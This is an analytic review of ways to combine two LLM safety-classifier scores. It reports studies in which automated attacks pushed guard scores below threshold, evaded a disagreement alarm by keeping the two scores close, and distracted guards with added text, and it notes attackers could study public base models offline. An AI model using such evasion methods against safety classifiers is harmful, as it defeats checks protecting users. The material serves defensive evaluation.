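A service that computes two scores can use the gap between them as well as the mean. If an attack lowers one classifier's score and leaves the other's high, the gap is a warning sign. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested this with a small classifier he fine-tuned from DeBERTa-v3. An automated attack on 100 harmful prompts left 49 with a score below 0.5. He then scored those 49 with Llama Guard 3, which the attack hadn't targeted, and raised an alarm if the gap was larger than it was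 for 95% of clean inputs.

The alarm caught 37 of the 49. It went off for only 6 when random text of the same length replaced the attack, so it wasn't just reacting to gibberish. Replacing Llama Guard with another classifier, Text-Moderation, raised the number caught to 46. Using both classifiers caught 48, though two alarms also produce more false alarms than one.

Averaging would probably have done worse on these inputs. The mean gap between DeBERTa and Llama Guard was 0.78. If DeBERTa scores a typical attack at 0.05, Llama Guard scores it at about 0.83, and the mean is 0.44. A service that blocks at 0.5 would let that attack through, although the gap would have triggered the alarm. Calibration or a lower threshold might fix this, but the example suggests that a service should check the gap before averaging the scores.

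In another test, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, the alarm caught only 1 of 50 harmful prompts. Both models gave these prompts high harm scores, about 0.8 on average, so there was little disagreement to detect. The ordinary threshold would have blocked most of them anyway. A service should worry more about attacks that both models score near zero, because the gap is just as small and neither the alarm nor the average can catch them.

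A base model and its tuned version would also give different scores to some harmless prompts, such as the safe-deposit question in the bank example, where the gap was 0.70. If such prompts are common, the service has to set the alarm threshold so high that it will miss many attacks. A large gap is therefore a better reason to run a slower check than to block the customer.

#### When the attacker knows about the second classifier

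Leong also tested attackers who had access to both classifiers. He used versions of one DeBERTa classifier saved at different points in the same training run. On 11 of 20 prompts, the attack ended with both versions scoring below 0.5. Some of those prompts had scored that low from the start, so a better figure is the attack's success on 6 of the 13 prompts that both versions had originally flagged.

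An attack aimed at one version also fooled another in only 2 of the 28 cases where the second version had originally flagged the prompt. The 28 cases came from just ten prompts, so they aren't independent.

Leong then had the attacker also try to keep the two scores close together, to avoid setting off the alarm. With one pair of versions, 6 of 20 prompts ended with both scores low and close together. With another pair, 7 of 10 did. He didn't record all the original scores, so some of these prompts may never have been flagged. Even so, the results differ enough between pairs that one pair's result can't safely be assumed to hold for another.

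The same weakness had appeared in image classifiers nine years earlier. One of the defences that He et al. broke compares a classifier's outputs for an original image and for simplified copies, and flags the image if they differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy against attackers who didn't know about the defence, but those who did could produce images that the classifier consistently mislabelled across all the copies.

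### What shared weights might mean

No published study appears to have tested attacks on the average of a base model's score and its adapter's, so how well the average resists them has to be inferred from related experiments.

The two models share tokens and weights, which is a reason to expect them to fail on the same inputs. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse a similar problem for classifiers trained on one dataset. Retraining on the same data can fix joint failures that come from randomness in training, but not those that come from gaps in the data. For example, if a kind of input makes up 0.1% of the population, a random sample of 2,000 has about a 14% chance of containing none of it. When that happens, every classifier trained on the sample lacks evidence about that kind of input. A base model and its adapter share whatever gaps pretraining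 left, except those that the adapter's own training data fills.

The amount of weights two models share doesn't reliably predict how often they fail together. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measured how often models built for different tasks failed the same people or groups, compared with what their separate failure rates would predict. In the text experiments, a method that left 99.92% of the pretrained weights unchanged led to about as much shared failure as fine-tuning all of them. In the image experiments, models with no shared pretraining had the most failures in common. So an adapter that adds less than 1% to a model's weights could still change which attacks the model misses.

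Evidence from numerical estimates is also mixed. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. The correlation between a base model and its tuned version probably falls between those two figures, but these models were estimating quantities and nobody was attacking them.

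The most relevant result compares a guard with retrained versions of itself. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) studies attacks in which added text distracts a guard from the harmful part of an input. The original guard cleared 75% of the attacked inputs. On a set of 290 items, three versions trained to resist the attack cleared 0.5% to 1.6%. The original and one of the trained versions performed almost equally well on clean content, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80.

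Here the two models clearly didn't fail on the same inputs, despite their common origin, but only the fine-tuned guard brought a benefit. Averaging in the original guard's score would add little on clean content and could bring back the weakness that training had removed, because its low scores on attacked inputs could pull the mean below the threshold. The original model was already a guard, so a base model with no safety training might behave differently, but averaging would create the same risk for an adapter trained on a known attack.

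A service can keep its adapter private, but many base models are public, so an attacker could study one of the two averaged models without sending the service any prompts. Leong's results suggest that an attack found this way might not evade the tuned model, but it might still evade the average by pushing the base score close to zero. This last point is an inference from how averaging works, and nobody seems to have measured how often such an attack would succeed.

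Averaging could also make attacks harder. If the base model still gives high scores to attacks that fool the adapter, the attacker has to push the tuned score much lower than if the tuned model were used alone, which may take more attempts than most attackers will make. To find out which effect is larger, testers would have to attack both the mean and the tuned model alone, using more than one kind of attack, with the same effort and false positive rate for each.
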